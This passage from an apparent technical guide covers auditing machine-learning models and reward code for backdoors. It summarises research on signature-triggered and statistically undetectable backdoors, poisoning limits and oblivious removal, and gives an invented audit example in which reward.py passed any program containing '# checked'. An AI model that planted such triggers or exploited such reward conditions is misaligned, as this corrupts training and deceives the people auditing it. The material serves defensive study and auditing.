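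A similar addition to the software that runs Python could recognise reward.py and change its result. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a defence. In the simplest case, the auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, trusted compiler, then uses the compiler this produces to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source lacks, the final file matches the suspect compiler's executable bit for bit.

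Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The second compiler must not contain the same attack, and somebody still has to read the source, as with a reproducible build. An easier but partial check for a reward function is to run it on the saved answers with two independently developed implementations of Python and compare the results.

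### Backdoors protected by cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can give a classifier backdoors that no efficient test will find.

The first applies to any classifier but assumes that the auditor can only submit inputs. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes its output if it finds one. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. An auditor who could read the model's code might notice the signature check.

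The second also gives the auditor the parameters and the training data, but it covers only particular training methods. One is random Fourier features, which builds a model on randomly chosen features of the input. The trainer follows the method faithfully and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in noisy data.

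*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) later adapted the approach to modern image classifiers. In one test, the trigger made the backdoored model label ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean model, while overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) constructed backdoored networks that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish from honestly trained ones. The construction requires a fixed random first layer, among other restrictions. They also note a weakness in the 2022 construction based on random features, where an outsider can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does.

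The TrojAI detectors found many backdoors, but a clean model scan cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a trainer who chose the method and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, which would block attacks that tamper only with those. In a reward audit, an outsider could choose the random seed after the team has fixed the code.

An attacker who relies on a hidden reward condition has limited freedom to make the trigger hard to detect. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned data, including preference data that passes through a reward model. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by the same procedure. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the model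 can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

Kaneko's argument probably also applies to reward code, although Kaneko does not discuss it. A policy that sees only rewards could not learn to recognise a valid digital signature. A metric does not need to train a policy, so a signature check in metric code would work. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing a trigger from known examples, and an auditor who has not yet found the backdoor has none.

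### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that remove backdoors without detecting them, which it compares to washing hands without first looking for germs. Suppose a program $P$ adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, a user picks a random $u$, uses $P$ to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum, though the user never learns which inputs were faulty.

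The researchers proved similar guarantees for models whose correct outputs are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. These guarantees depend on the task but hold however someone tampered with the model. Few reinforcement learning tasks are likely to have such a simple structure, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary.

The same idea is easier to apply to reward code. A team can train the next model with the reference implementation even if it has not decided whether the original was malicious. This removes any condition that exists only in the original code.

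### A model audit statement

"We found no backdoor" tells a reader almost nothing, because an audit that ran ten tests could truthfully make the same claim. A useful statement names the exact files, gives the numbers behind each conclusion and lists the triggers that the work would have missed. For the coding example, with invented results, it might read:

- Scope: The auditor examined reward.py, metric.py and runtests at the listed hashes, the original training run and its ten checkpoints, and a second run with the repaired reward. The audit did not cover the starting model, the origin of the 8,000 problems or the code that updates the parameters.
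- Methods: The auditor traced every input to the reward and the score, compared all logged values with an independent reference implementation, and used a solver on the repaired reward.py. The auditor also scored the new model's answers to 30,000 further problems.
- Coverage: The comparison included all 64,000 rewards from each run and all 5,000 checkpoint results. The solver proved that the repaired reward.py returns 1 only when runtests reports no failures.
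- Findings: The original reward.py passed any program that contained `# checked`, which changed 38 rewards in the first run. The change history does not show whether this was deliberate. The team retrained the model from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, and every reward in the second run matched the reference. The further 30,000 answers produced no errors, so with 95% confidence the verifier misjudges fewer than one in 10,000 answers to problems of this kind.
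- Triggers the audit would have missed: A condition in runtests could have escaped if no tested answer activated it. The audit would also have missed a condition in Python or the hardware that altered both implementations in the same way, a backdoor already present in the starting model, and one that poisoned problems taught through correct rewards. The conclusions do not apply to files with other hashes.
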